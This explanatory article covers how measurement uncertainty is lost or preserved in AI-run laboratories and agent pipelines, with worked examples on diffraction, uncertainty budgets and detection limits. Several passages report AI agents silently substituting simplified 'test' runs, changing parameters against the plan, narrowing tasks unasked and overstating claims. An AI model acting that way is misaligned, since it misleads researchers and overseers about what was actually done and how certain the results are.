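# Carrying measurement uncertainty into scientific conclusions in AI-assisted research

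## From an instrument's reading to a scientific claim

Measurement uncertainty is the doubt that remains about a quantity after someone has measured it. Scientists usually state it as a standard uncertainty, the standard deviation of the values one could reasonably assign to the quantity. Suppose a laboratory measures the spacing between layers of atoms as 2.967 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and the published value for a known compound is 2.976. The two values disagree if the standard uncertainty is 0.001 ångströms, but the spacings may well be the same if it is 0.01.

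AI research systems now do much of the work between a measurement and the published conclusion. They are software, usually built on language models, that plans experiments or analyses, interprets the results and reports conclusions, with or without robots. Many are agents, which are language models that run in a loop and can use tools such as code, databases or instruments. In a self-driving laboratory, robots carry out the experiments and software uses the results to choose the next one. The measurement uncertainty can be lost whenever one part of an AI research system passes results to another, and the conclusion then looks more certain than the data allow.

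### The chain of steps

Suppose a robot mixes two powders, heats them in a furnace and puts the product into an X-ray diffractometer. This instrument shines X-rays on the powder and records how strongly they scatter at each angle. A crystal scatters strongly only at certain angles, which depend on the spacing between its layers of atoms, so the pattern of peaks can be used to identify the crystal. By morning, the system has gone through six steps and reported a new compound.

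The reading is the instrument's raw output, before anyone infers anything from it. Here, it is a count of X-ray photons at each of 3,000 angles. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, writes the general relation as z = g(q, s, e) + ε, where the signal z depends on the true quantity q, the instrument's state s, its surroundings e, and an error term ε. A drifting detector or a warm room can therefore change the counts while the powder stays the same.

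Software then turns the counts into a measured value. It finds a peak at 30.10° and converts the angle to a spacing with Bragg's law, d = λ / (2 sin θ), where λ is the wavelength of the X-rays and θ is half the measured angle. With a wavelength of 1.5406 ångströms, the spacing is 2.967 ångströms. But if the surface of the powder sat a little under 0.2 millimetres too high in an instrument with a radius of 200 millimetres, the measured angle would be about 0.1° too high. The true spacing would then be 2.976 ångströms, which is the spacing of the known compound.

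Detection means deciding whether a peak is there. Photon counts fluctuate by roughly the square root of their average, so a background of 100 counts varies by about 10 either way. A count of 115 or more occurs by chance at about 7% of angles, so a scan of 3,000 angles would contain about 200 such bumps that no crystal produced.

To identify a material, the system compares its peaks with a database of known compounds, and a pattern without a match becomes a candidate for a new material. But a known compound can also fail to match if its peaks have shifted or it is missing from the database, and so can a mixture of two known compounds. Doubts about whether materials were really new led to a correction of a 2023 paper from the A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory in Berkeley, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*.

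The identification is then used to test a hypothesis, such as that the two starting powders react to form a stable compound with this structure. Even a correct identification may not support the hypothesis, because the crystals could have grown from a contaminant in the crucible. The last step is writing the conclusion, and the same night's work could be described as "We made a new compound" or as "one scan of one sample matched no entry in the database."

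An early error can pass through later steps even when they all work correctly. King therefore separates the physical event, the measurement, the processed data and the claim, and points out that a pipeline can correctly process the wrong file.

### Random, systematic and shared error

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as error that varies unpredictably between repeats. Averaging n independent repeats reduces it, giving a mean whose standard uncertainty is that of one repeat divided by the square root of n. Systematic error stays constant between repeats or varies predictably, and the JCGM notes that its causes can be unknown. Averaging does not reduce a constant offset.

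The misplaced powder shows how random and systematic errors interact. If repeated scans scatter by 0.02° and the powder's height adds a constant 0.10°, then after one scan the peak lies five standard uncertainties from the position expected for the known compound. Averaging 16 scans reduces the random part to 0.005°, so the same false difference becomes 20 standard uncertainties and looks more convincing. If the robot had emptied and refilled the holder before each scan, the height would have varied too, and part of the systematic error would have been visible as scatter.

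A shared error affects several results at once. If two laboratories each misidentify a sample one time in ten, for unrelated reasons, both get the same sample wrong about one time in a hundred. If every mistake comes from a faulty database that both use, they are wrong together one time in ten, and their agreement adds no evidence. King warns that laboratories with identical software and equipment may share systematic errors. The same problem arises when one AI agent checks another. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) rates independent data, alternative methods and physical tests as stronger checks than agreement among agents built from similar foundations.

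### Two meanings of calibration

Instrument calibration means comparing an instrument with a known reference so that its readings can be converted into true units. The JCGM describes two stages. The first establishes how the instrument's indications relate to the values of measurement standards, with the uncertainties of both. The second uses that relation to turn a new indication into a result. For the diffractometer, an operator scans a reference powder with certified spacings and corrects for any offset. This would reveal a misaligned detector but not a badly filled sample holder, which affects only that sample, unless the operator mixed some reference powder into the sample.

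A stated probability is calibrated when it matches how often claims given that probability turn out to be true. If software labels 100 diffraction patterns "new compound, 90%", about 90 of them should be new. If only 60 are, the probability is badly calibrated, even if the diffractometer is well aligned. Laboratories need both the instrument and the probabilities to be calibrated, and a certificate for the instrument is no evidence about the percentages that a language model attaches to its conclusions.

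### Prior, posterior and Bayes factor

How far evidence should change someone's mind about a hypothesis depends on how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand. The prior is the probability of the hypothesis before considering the evidence, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

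In a hypothetical run, the robot makes 1,000 samples, 50 of which contain a new compound. The software correctly finds no match for 80% of the new compounds, but it also finds no match for 10% of the other samples because of shifted peaks, mixtures and gaps in the database.

| | No match found | Match found | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| New compound | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No new compound | 95 | 855 | 950 |
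| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The prior probability that a sample contains a new compound is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. A missing match has a probability of 80% if the compound is new and 10% if it is not, so its Bayes factor is 8. Of the 135 samples without a match, 40 contain a new compound, so the posterior is about 30%. A compound without a match is therefore still more likely to be known than new. With a prior of 50%, the same evidence would give a posterior of 89%.

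A second test can raise the 30% if it does not fail on the same samples. Scanning the same badly filled holder again would mostly reproduce the 95 false candidates. An assay that works on a different principle and does not share the diffraction scan's main errors could remove many of them.

### What the uncertainty of a conclusion has to cover

The error bar on a peak position covers only a small part of the uncertainty about a new compound. King argues that uncertainty should include more than the standard error from one fitted model, and identifies most of the sources of uncertainty listed below. The examples are about the diffraction robot unless they mention another experiment.

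- Sampling: the scan covers a pinch of powder from one batch, and the next batch may come out differently.
- Measurement: counts fluctuate, detectors drift and holders sit at the wrong height.
- Sample identity: the vial in the diffractometer may not be the vial in the record.
- Protocol execution: a robot told to dispense 100 microlitres may dispense some other volume because of a blockage, evaporation or drift. King rates a log of the command as weaker evidence than a balance, an image or a flow sensor that confirms the transfer.
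- Processing choices: subtracting the background or smoothing the pattern can create a weak peak or remove one. Where several procedures are defensible, King would have the system try them all and see whether the conclusion survives.
- Model choice: a fit that assumes one crystal structure may give a strange new structure where a fit with two would give a dull mixture.
- Selection: the system reports the most unusual of several hundred samples, and part of what made it unusual may be luck.

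The error introduced by selecting the best result is easy to overlook because nothing is wrong with the winning sample itself. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, built this problem into a simulated task at ARIA, a British research funding agency. GPT and Gemini models had to find a good material by adjusting 40 ingredients. Every experiment returned noisy estimates of the material's properties, but the simulator calculated the final score without the noise. A model that submitted a candidate because of one lucky measurement therefore scored worse than that measurement had indicated.

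### What AI research systems do today

King sorts the field into four overlapping classes. Predictive systems, such as AlphaFold for protein structures, do no experiments and make predictions for questions that people have framed. Agentic systems use language models to search the literature, write code, analyse data and draft reports. Self-driving laboratories choose and run physical experiments within a space that people have defined, often to optimise something such as reaction yield. Integrated "AI Scientists" also form, test and revise hypotheses. King's early example is Adam, a robot that studied yeast genetics in the 2000s. The classes matter for uncertainty because evidence enters at different points in each. A predicted structure has no instrument reading of its own, while a self-driving laboratory can have thousands of readings and no explicit hypothesis.

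*A Survey of AI Scientists* (Tie, Zhou and Sun, 2025) found that most of the 50 or more systems it reviewed were strong at only two or three of six research stages. Systems now cover longer stretches of the work. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues) describes an agent at the University of Toronto that built the robot skills it needed and then ran a 96-well experiment on quantum dots, tiny light-emitting crystals, through 19 robotic stages. Researchers set the goals and approved the plans. The protocol problem appears in the paper's chart of the incubator's temperature, which gives a setpoint of 60 °C and notes that gaps mark unlogged periods. For those periods, the record holds the intended temperature but no measured one.

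People also step in when results look too good or equipment fails. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026) reports on a Google system that designed molecules and tested them with a liquid-handling robot. In a screen involving the protein myoglobin, the system classed one design as an improvement until an added control showed that the molecule did not recognise its target. The system then changed its design rules, and the next round went better. Google's researchers still review the sequences, check the protocols and supervise the robot. Scientific American describes a graduate student at the A-Lab who gets an alert at night when a rack jams and can check the cameras from bed. People at the lab still have to verify and interpret the results.

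Scientists who use AI agents give most of their attention to plans, breakdowns and finished results. They give much less to the raw readings in between, and that share will probably shrink. In Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, the computational biologist Natasha Latysheva expects scientists to start the workday by reviewing what their agents ran overnight. How much of the measurement uncertainty they can reconstruct then depends on what the agents saved.

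### Why automation makes doubt easier to lose

Automated labs can run too many experiments for people to look at every trace. The drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million a week, according to Scientific American. Looking at one image from each would mean checking more than three a second around the clock. At that rate, an analysis that wrongly flags one inactive sample in a thousand produces about 2,200 false leads a week. Robots also remove some of the variation that used to reveal errors. A robot can repeat a systematic error "with exceptional precision", in King's words, whereas two technicians would have made different mistakes.

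Uncertainty can also be lost when results are summarised. Language models can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so long projects need to condense earlier material. Albert, the system that Rowstron and Chadha built for their simulated experiments, has a component called the Chronicler that compresses old raw logs into a knowledge base when space runs short. Later stages work from that summary and the recent log, and Rowstron and Chadha list loss of information during summarisation among the possible causes of failure. In the diffraction example, "135 samples without a match, about 30% of them likely to be new" could become "135 candidate compounds" after one summary and "135 new compounds" after a second, and no later stage could work out the 30% from that final version.

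*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to produce machine-learning papers with agents that shared files, in which details were lost between stages. Gemini 2.5 Pro planned and evaluated the work, and Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the code and text. The coding agent sometimes set its own parameters instead of consulting the plan, which left the people in charge unsure of the experimental conditions. At other times it ran a simplified "sample" or "test" version, and the failures carried into later stages. Three of the four attempts failed, but four is too few to estimate a failure rate, and much stronger models have appeared since.

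Newer agents still have this problem. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark from October, tested frontier agents on writing follow-ups to 15 papers from US national laboratories, in directions the original authors proposed. The submissions were unreliable and incomplete, which the analysis attributed partly to lenient verification and to agents reducing the scope of the task without being told to. Longer running times did not reliably produce better papers. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, notes that laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems. But each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, so a system can write many more claims than anyone will soon check. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) finds that the stages with the most autonomous activity do not always have the soundest checks.

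Automation could also record uncertainty more fully than people do. A machine can store exact times, temperatures, instrument settings, calibration records and raw signals for every sample. Few people record this much in their notebooks, and King counts this among the main arguments for automated science. It is harder to convey that uncertainty in the text people read. Language models write smooth prose whether the evidence is strong or weak, so readers don't get the warning that a colleague's hesitation would give them. Even for the one paper that Trehan and Chopra completed, people had to go through the draft with the model and tone down its claims.

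## Stating how uncertain each reading is

An uncertainty budget lists each source of uncertainty in a measured value and gives it a standard uncertainty. Building one means writing the equation that turns readings into a result, listing the quantities in it, working out the standard uncertainty of each, and combining these to get the uncertainty of the result. Laboratories from national standards institutes to industry follow the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, or GUM, whose main text is JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008).

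Software can combine the input uncertainties on its own once someone has written the equation and given each input a probability distribution. The GUM's supplement on simulation, which the legal-metrology organisation OIML reprints as *Evaluation of measurement data* (OIML, 2008), notes that the calculation then needs no further knowledge of measurement. But the JCGM calls the evaluation of uncertainty "neither a routine task nor a purely mathematical one". An AI research system is more likely to go wrong in writing the equation and choosing the distributions, because it has to know details such as which pump filled which vial and when someone last checked the detector.

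### Writing the measurement equation

Suppose a robot runs a reaction, dissolves the product in solvent and injects some of the solution into a chromatograph. This instrument separates the compounds in a mixture and records a peak for each, with an area proportional to the compound's concentration. The yield, which is the amount of product as a share of the most the reaction could have made, is then

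Y = (A × V) / (m × N)

where A is the peak area, V is the volume of solvent, m is the calibration slope (the peak area per unit of concentration) and N is the maximum possible amount of product. With an area of 1,440 units and a slope of 100 units per millimole per litre, the concentration is 14.4 millimoles per litre. In 5.00 millilitres of solvent, that makes 0.072 millimoles of product. If the maximum was 0.100, the yield is 72%. The example treats N as exact, although a real budget would include the weighing of the starting materials.

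One also has to decide what the result measures. In the JCGM's example of a steel bar about a metre long, one has to state the temperature and pressure to give its length to the nearest micrometre, but not to the nearest millimetre. For the reaction, 72% could mean the yield of one batch or the average yield of the recipe. The budget below is for the recipe's average.

The ISO/IEC (2021) guide to writing these equations recommends starting from a basic equation and adding effects from the measurement and the sample. Here, one might subtract a blank reading B from the area and multiply by a drift correction D. Both belong in the equation even if the best estimates are B = 0 and D = 1, because those estimates are uncertain and the calculated uncertainty omits any effect missing from the equation, however large.

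### Evaluating each input

The GUM calls an evaluation of uncertainty Type A if it uses the statistics of repeated observations and Type B if it uses other knowledge, such as a certificate, a manufacturer's specification or experience with similar instruments.

The peak area gets a Type A evaluation. In ten earlier runs of the recipe, the areas had a standard deviation of 2%, so the area from a single run has a standard uncertainty of 2%. That figure already includes everything that varies from run to run, including the pump's scatter, so a separate entry for that scatter would count it twice. Ten runs give only a rough estimate. By the JCGM's formula, a standard deviation from ten observations is itself uncertain by 24%, so the true scatter could easily be 1.5% or 2.5%. With 50 observations, the standard deviation would be uncertain by 10%.

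The robot measures reference solutions each morning. A straight-line fit to those readings gives the calibration slope, with a standard uncertainty of 1.5%.

The volume needs a Type B evaluation. The pump's manufacturer states that the error in the average volume is never more than 1.7% either way. Since there is no reason to favour any value inside those limits, the JCGM would treat them all as equally likely and divide 1.7% by √3, which gives a standard uncertainty of 1%. The divisor would be 1.96 if the quoted figure were a 95% interval, or 3 if it were a limit of three standard deviations. An agent that copied "±1.7%" from the data sheet as a standard uncertainty would overstate the volume's uncertainty by about 70%.

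Type A and Type B are easily confused with random and systematic error. The slope's uncertainty came from the scatter of repeated readings, but every yield calculated that day uses the same slope and so shares its error. The JCGM points out that a random component in one measurement can become systematic in a later measurement that uses the result. A budget should therefore also record which results share each input.

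A laboratory can also estimate uncertainty by testing the whole method on samples of known content, rather than building the budget input by input. It measures how far the results scatter and how much of the known amount they recover. *Evaluation of measurement uncertainty from in-house precision and recovery data* (Bettencourt da Silva, 2026) is a guide to this approach from Eurachem, the European analytical chemistry network. Testing the whole method can catch effects that nobody thought to include in the equation, but it gives less indication of which part of the robot to improve. A self-driving laboratory that changes its recipes every night may also have no known samples that resemble the new ones.

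### Combining the inputs

The GUM's propagation formula gives the uncertainty of a result y that depends on inputs x₁, x₂ and so on:

u²(y) = Σ cᵢ² u²(xᵢ) + 2 Σ cᵢ cⱼ u(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here, u(xᵢ) is the standard uncertainty of an input, and cᵢ is how much the result changes per unit change in that input (the partial derivative). The second sum covers every pair of inputs, and its last factor is their covariance, which measures how much their errors vary together. The covariance is zero if the errors are unrelated and equals the product of the two standard uncertainties if the errors always move together in proportion.

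When an equation only multiplies and divides unrelated inputs, the squares of their percentage uncertainties add up to the square of the result's percentage uncertainty. For one run with input uncertainties of 2%, 1.5% and 1%, the sum is 2² + 1.5² + 1² = 7.25, and its square root is 2.7%. The yield of 72% therefore has a standard uncertainty of 2.7% of 72%, or 1.9 percentage points.

The covariance matters when inputs share an error. In the JCGM's example, a laboratory calibrates ten 1,000-ohm resistors against the same standard, which has a standard uncertainty of 0.1 ohms, and connects them in series. If the standard is off, all ten are off in the same direction, so the series has an uncertainty of 1 ohm. Leaving out the covariance would give 0.32 ohms.

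Repeated runs on one robot have the same problem. Suppose the robot runs the recipe four times with the same slope and pump. Each yield has a variance of 7.25 (in squared per cent), and any two yields have a covariance of 1.5² + 1² = 3.25. The formula gives their average a variance of (4 × 7.25 + 12 × 3.25) / 16 = 4.25, so its uncertainty is 2.1%. Dividing 2.7% by the square root of four would give 1.35%, which is too low because it ignores the covariance.

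| Runs averaged | Correct uncertainty | If all errors were random |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 2.1% | 1.35% |
| 16 | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 1.8% | 0.3% |

More runs cannot reduce the uncertainty below 1.8%, the square root of 3.25. An automated system can easily miss this limit, because a results table with 100 yields looks the same whether or not they share a calibration. Suppose a program repeats its best recipe until the error bar is below 1%. If it calculates the error bar by dividing the uncertainty of a single run by the square root of the number of runs, it will stop after eight runs, when the true uncertainty is still 1.9%.

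After four runs, the slope accounts for more than half of the variance in the budget. Measuring four times as many reference solutions would halve the slope's uncertainty and bring the total uncertainty down to 1.6%, which is lower than any number of extra runs could achieve.

Shared errors can also cancel when two yields are compared, so a laboratory can know which of two catalysts is better without knowing either yield very well. Suppose a second catalyst gives a yield of 75%, again averaged over four runs with the same slope and pump. The slope and volume cancel in the ratio of the two yields, leaving only the uncertainty from the peak areas, which is 1.4%. The difference of about 4% is therefore nearly three standard uncertainties. If the software treated the yields as unrelated, it would calculate an uncertainty of 2.9% and might report that the difference was not significant.

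The GUM allows a final report to give an expanded uncertainty, which is the standard uncertainty multiplied by a coverage factor k. With k = 2, the interval covers about 95% of the plausible values if their distribution is roughly normal. The four-run average would be reported as 72% ± 3 percentage points (k = 2). The GUM says k should always be stated, because anyone who uses the result later has to divide by it to recover the standard uncertainty. It also advises correcting a known offset instead of widening the interval to cover it.

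### When to simulate instead

The propagation formula treats the equation as a straight line near the measured values. This works for the yield because its inputs vary by only 1% or 2%, so the curvature would shift the 72% by less than 0.02 percentage points. The approximation can be badly wrong when the equation curves strongly over the range of plausible inputs.

*Amending an inconsistency in JCGM 100:2008 (GUM 1995 with minor corrections)* (Bich and Pennecchi, 2025) gives a simple example, the sum of two squares, x₁² + x₂². Both inputs have a best estimate of zero and a standard uncertainty of 0.005. Because the slope of a square is zero at zero, the GUM's first-order formula gives a result of exactly 0 with no uncertainty. But any error in either input makes the sum larger, and the correct average is 0.00005, with a standard uncertainty of the same size. If the best estimate of the first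 input is instead 0.050, ten times its uncertainty, the formula is nearly right, giving an uncertainty of 0.000500 against the correct 0.000502. Software that calculates a signal's power from its two components uses an equation of this form, so the formula is least reliable for the weakest signals.

In this example, both the estimate and its uncertainty are wrong. Bich (2025), in *Motivation for AMENDMENT 1 to JCGM 100:2008 (GUM:1995 with minor corrections)*, explains that parts of the GUM corrected the estimate for curvature but the main text did not. JCGM's *GUM* page now lists a 2026 amendment on the subject. The amendment should make little difference to routine calibration, where laboratories seldom need the extra terms, but software written from the older text may lack the correction.

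Monte Carlo propagation avoids the straight-line approximation by simulating the measurement many times. As the OIML supplement describes it, the procedure is:

1. Give each input a probability distribution, such as a normal distribution for the peak area and equal probability between two limits for the volume.
2. Draw a random value for each input and calculate the result.
3. Do this many times, perhaps 100,000, and sort the results.
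4. Take their average as the estimate and their standard deviation as the standard uncertainty. Cutting off 2.5% of the results at each end leaves a 95% interval.

Ratios with a small denominator are a common reason to simulate. Suppose a product's peak has an area of 1,000 and a by-product's peak has an area of 10, with a standard uncertainty of 3. The formula gives a ratio of 100 and a 95% interval from about 41 to 159. A simulation gives an interval from about 63 to 240, because a slightly smaller by-product peak raises the ratio a lot. The interval is the better result to report here, since an occasional draw close to zero produces an enormous ratio and the average and standard deviation may never settle.

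A simulation also has to handle shared errors correctly. For the average of four runs, each trial should draw one slope and one volume error for all four runs, and a separate peak area for each run. If the code draws a new slope and volume error for every run, it gives the same false 1.35% as before, even with 100,000 trials.

The minutes of JCGM's *27th Meeting* (2025) describe Monte Carlo as the "gold standard" because it works for any equation and any distribution. The formula is quicker and makes it easy to see which input matters most. A sensible compromise is to run both when setting up a new measurement and keep the formula if the results agree, though neither method can account for an input that was left out.

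### Errors typical of automated equipment

Drift is a slow change in an instrument's response. Suppose a detector loses 3% of its sensitivity over a night of 96 runs, while the robot works through its recipes from the coolest to the hottest. The drift will lower the measured yields of the hottest recipes by 3% relative to the coolest. Running the recipes in random order turns this false trend into extra scatter and raises the random error only from 2% to about 2.2%. If random order is impractical, for example because a furnace takes hours to cool, the robot can alternate between a few heating and cooling passes.

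Randomising the order hides drift without measuring it, so the robot should also measure a stable reference sample at intervals. The JCGM suggests comparing the average of the first half of a series with that of the second. With eight reference readings in the night, the two averages would differ by 1.5%, but the difference would have an uncertainty of 1.4%, so one night's check could easily miss the drift. If the same drift occurred on ten nights, the combined readings would reveal it, so reference readings should be kept on one long control chart instead of being judged night by night.

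Carry-over is material from one sample that gets into the next, usually through a needle, tube or pipette tip. If 0.5% of each sample stays behind, a reaction with no product will appear to have a yield of 0.45% when it follows one with a yield of 90%. This hardly matters for a yield of 72%, but it could make a failed reaction look like a faint success, and it raises the detection limit. Comparing two blanks run in a row straight after the strongest sample is a useful test for carry-over. A blank at the start of the night will not show the problem because nothing came before it. Carry-over only adds material, so it does not average out over repeats. Running samples in random order at least stops the same recipe from always following the strongest one, and recording the order lets software check whether high readings tend to follow other high readings.

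Many robots work with plates of 96 small wells, in 8 rows of 12, and a well's position can change its reading. The 36 wells around the edge may lose more solvent to evaporation, for example, or warm up faster. If edge wells read 4% high and all the control samples sit in the first and last columns, every sample in the middle will look 4% too low compared with the controls. A laboratory can detect the effect by filling an entire plate with the same solution. With a random error of 2% per well, the difference between the averages of the 36 edge wells and the 60 inner wells has an uncertainty of 0.4%, so an effect of 4% would be obvious. Leaving the edge empty avoids the problem but gives up more than a third of the plate. Placing samples at random uses every well but adds scatter.

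A pump can dispense the wrong volume in every run or only in some. Repeating runs cannot reveal a constant offset, but weighing the dispensed liquid can. At room temperature, 5.00 millilitres of water should weigh about 4.99 grams, so an average of 4.94 grams would mean that the pump delivers about 1% too little. A bubble or a partial blockage affects only some runs. If the pump then delivers 4.5 millilitres of solvent instead of 5.00, the solution is more concentrated than the software assumes, and a yield of 72% appears as 80%, which looks like a discovery. If this happens in one run out of 50, about 8% of four-run averages will include at least one faulty run.

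A standard deviation describes occasional faults poorly, and the JCGM does not intend measures of uncertainty to cover blunders. Using a balance or flow sensor on every run is a better way to catch these faults, because the command log contains only the requested volume. The laboratory should set the rule for rejecting a run in advance and base it on the weight or flow. If software rejects runs because their yields look odd, it will tend to keep faulty runs whose yields happen to look normal.

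Software that chooses experiments should also handle these errors. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026) recommends judging such software partly by its robustness to noise, occasional failures and drift, and suggests adding a known drift to a simulated laboratory to measure how much performance drops. It also recommends publishing the noise models and logs from evaluations.

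### Repeat readings and fresh preparations

Injecting the same solution ten times measures only the variation from the chromatograph. To include variation from weighing, mixing and heating, a researcher has to repeat the reaction itself. The JCGM warns that repeated observations of a single sample are not independent repeats if the aim is to measure a property of the material in general, and that the variation between samples then has to be added.

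Suppose repeat injections of one solution scatter by 0.5%, while the areas from fresh reactions scatter by the 2% in the budget. Almost all of that 2% comes from differences of about 1.9% between reactions. Ten readings of one reaction would reduce the reading error to 0.16%, and an error bar based on them would be correct for that reaction. But the result would still have a random uncertainty of 1.9% as an estimate of the recipe's average. Two readings of each of five reactions also take ten injections, but reduce that random uncertainty to 0.9%. In both cases, the shared errors in the slope and volume add to the uncertainty.

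Repeat readings take little effort, and they are the right choice when the question is about one object, such as whether a particular vial contains a contaminant. They also help locate a problem. If readings differ between fresh batches but not between repeats, the chromatograph is probably fine.

Taking a reading sometimes changes the sample. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* discusses materials that move in response to a stimulus and wear out over repeated cycles. The material is more worn at the tenth cycle than at the first, so averaging the ten readings would mix measurement error with real fatigue.

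### Repeats across days and machines

Repeatability is how closely results agree when the same equipment repeats the same procedure within a short time, while reproducibility is how closely they agree when conditions change, such as the day, the machine or the laboratory. Robots can have excellent repeatability but poor reproducibility because they repeat their systematic errors exactly.

A laboratory can measure both by running one recipe four times a day for five days, with a fresh calibration each morning. Suppose the runs within a day scatter by 2%. If nothing else varied, the daily averages would scatter by 1%. If they scatter by 1.8% instead, something that changes from day to day adds about 1.5%, since 1.8² − 1² is about 1.5². This matches the budget's figure for the slope, but the check is rough because an estimate of day-to-day scatter from only five days is uncertain by about 35%.

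Spreading the twenty runs over five days instead of one, with five separate calibrations, also reduces the uncertainty from 1.9% to 1.3%, because the errors in the slope partly average out. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the pump. Dividing the runs equally between two pumps with unrelated errors would reduce the total to 1.1%, and a difference between the pumps' results would reveal an offset that could not be detected with either pump alone. However, if every morning's reference solutions came from the same faulty bottle, all five calibrations would share its error, and another five days of runs would not reduce it.

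The scatter of repeats can also test the uncertainty budget, as long as it is compared only with the errors that can vary between those repeats. Runs on one day should scatter by about 2%, not the full 2.7%. If they scatter by 5%, the budget is missing a source of error. If they scatter by 0.5%, the robot may have measured the same vial several times and recorded the readings as separate runs.

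## Deciding whether anything was detected

Instruments give some signal even when there is nothing to measure. Suppose we also use the chromatograph from the yield example to test for a by-product. Injections of pure solvent, called blanks, give peak areas that average zero after background subtraction and scatter with a standard deviation s of 3 units. A reading of 6 units could be a trace of by-product or noise. The system needs a threshold for reporting "detected" and an estimate of how much by-product could be present without the reading crossing that threshold.

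Lloyd Currie, a chemist at what is now the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gave these two quantities separate names in 1968. Chemists had been using "detection limit" for both. NIST's *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination* recounts that Currie applied eight published definitions to the same radioactivity measurement and got answers that differed by a factor of nearly 1,000.

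### Critical level and detection limit

The critical level is the threshold a reading must exceed to count as a detection. If blank readings follow a normal distribution, 5% of them exceed 1.645s, so setting the critical level there gives a 5% false alarm rate. For the by-product, the critical level is 4.9 units.

The detection limit is the smallest true amount that the method will detect with a stated reliability. If the true amount equals the critical level, noise pushes half of the readings below that level. For 95% of readings to exceed it, the true amount has to be 1.645s higher, at 3.29s. That is 9.9 units, or a yield of 0.5% in the earlier example.

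A reading of 6 units therefore counts as a detection even though it is below the detection limit. Chromatography Online's *The Limit of Detection* explains that the detection limit helps in choosing a method beforehand and should not be used to judge a result afterwards. Software that reported "not detected" for every reading below 9.9 units would miss half the samples that contain 9.9 units.

Measuring how much is present requires a larger signal than detecting that something is there. Currie's determination limit, the level at which the standard uncertainty falls to 10% of the measured value, is 10s for a well-known blank, or 30 units here.

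The names can still mislead software that reads method sheets. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Method Detection Limit* defines a "method detection limit" as the lowest measured concentration distinguishable from blanks with 99% confidence. *Detection and Quantification (Quantitation)* points out that this is a critical level. The formula in *limit of detection*, from the international chemistry union IUPAC, is the average blank plus k standard deviations, which is also a threshold for readings. With k = 3, the threshold for the by-product would be 9 units. An agent might conclude from a reading below 9 that the sample contains less than 9 units, but a sample with exactly 9 units gives a reading below 9 half the time.

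### When the blank is uncertain

The factors 1.645 and 3.29 apply when the laboratory knows the blank's average and scatter from long experience. If a robot measures one blank beside each sample and subtracts it, the difference between the two readings scatters by √2 × s, which raises the factors to 2.33 and 4.65. Averaging n blanks reduces the multiplier from √2 to √(1 + 1/n). If the laboratory also estimates s from those few blanks, a larger value from Student's t distribution replaces 1.645.

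| What the laboratory knows about the blank | Critical level | Detection limit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average and s both well known | 1.645s | 3.29s |
| s well known, one blank per sample | 2.33s | 4.65s |
| Both estimated from ten blanks | 1.92s | about 3.7s |
| Both estimated from four blanks | 2.63s | about 5.0s |

A program that estimates the mean and standard deviation (s) of the blank from four blanks, but still sets the detection threshold at 1.645s above the mean, will have a false alarm rate of about 12% instead of 5%. Running more blanks and counting how many are reported as "detected" would reveal the problem.

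The blanks also have to go through the same steps as the samples, including being run after strong samples. The critical level here corresponds to a yield of only 0.25%, so the carry-over in the earlier example would be enough to produce a false detection.

### A non-detection is an upper bound

A reading of 2 units is below the critical level, but it doesn't show that the sample contains no by-product. Adding 1.645s gives a 95% upper limit of 6.9 units, or a yield of 0.35%. The highest reading that counts as a non-detection, 4.9 units, has an upper limit of 9.9 units, the same as the detection limit. So if a result is recorded only as "not detected", the detection limit is the upper bound to use. It is also a sensible bound when noise makes a reading so negative that the calculated upper limit falls below zero.

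The simplest good practice is to store every reading, including negative ones, with its uncertainty, because the average of unedited readings is unbiased. Many programs instead store a zero for a non-detection. Others return an error such as "no peak found", and a later script deletes every row with a missing value.

These two habits cause opposite errors. Suppose one recipe makes 6 units of by-product and an improved recipe makes 3. With s = 3 and a threshold of 4.9 units, the averages over many runs would be:

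| Treatment of non-detections | Old recipe | Improved recipe | Apparent ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Keep the readings | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Record zero | 5.0 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Drop the run | 7.8 | 6.7 | 1.2 |

Recording zeros exaggerates the improvement, and dropping the runs almost hides it. An analyst can spot the first practice by many exact zeros with no values between zero and the threshold, and the second by a results table with fewer rows than the robot's log. Dropping runs that failed for reasons unrelated to the amount of product, such as a jammed rack, does no harm, but a run marked as failed because there was too little product to see is a result.

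If the original readings are gone, a censored likelihood can use what remains. It gives each detected reading xᵢ the probability density of that value, and each non-detection the probability of a reading anywhere below the threshold c. For k non-detections, the likelihood of a true amount μ is

L(μ) = Πᵢ (1/s) φ((xᵢ − μ)/s) × [Φ((c − μ)/s)]ᵏ

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. The best estimate is the μ that makes L largest. Suppose six of ten runs of the old recipe gave detections averaging 7.8 units, and the other four say only "below 4.9". The likelihood peaks at about 5.8 units, close to the true 6, whereas recording zeros would give 4.7 and dropping the runs would give 7.8.

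If all ten runs are non-detections, the likelihood has no peak at a positive amount, but it still gives a bound. If the true amount were 3 units, ten non-detections would happen only 5% of the time, so 3 units is a 95% upper limit, much lower than the 9.9 units from one run. This assumes that all ten runs have the same true amount and independent errors. If the amounts vary between samples, the model also has to describe how they vary, and the answer depends heavily on that choice when most results are non-detections.

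### Many channels at once

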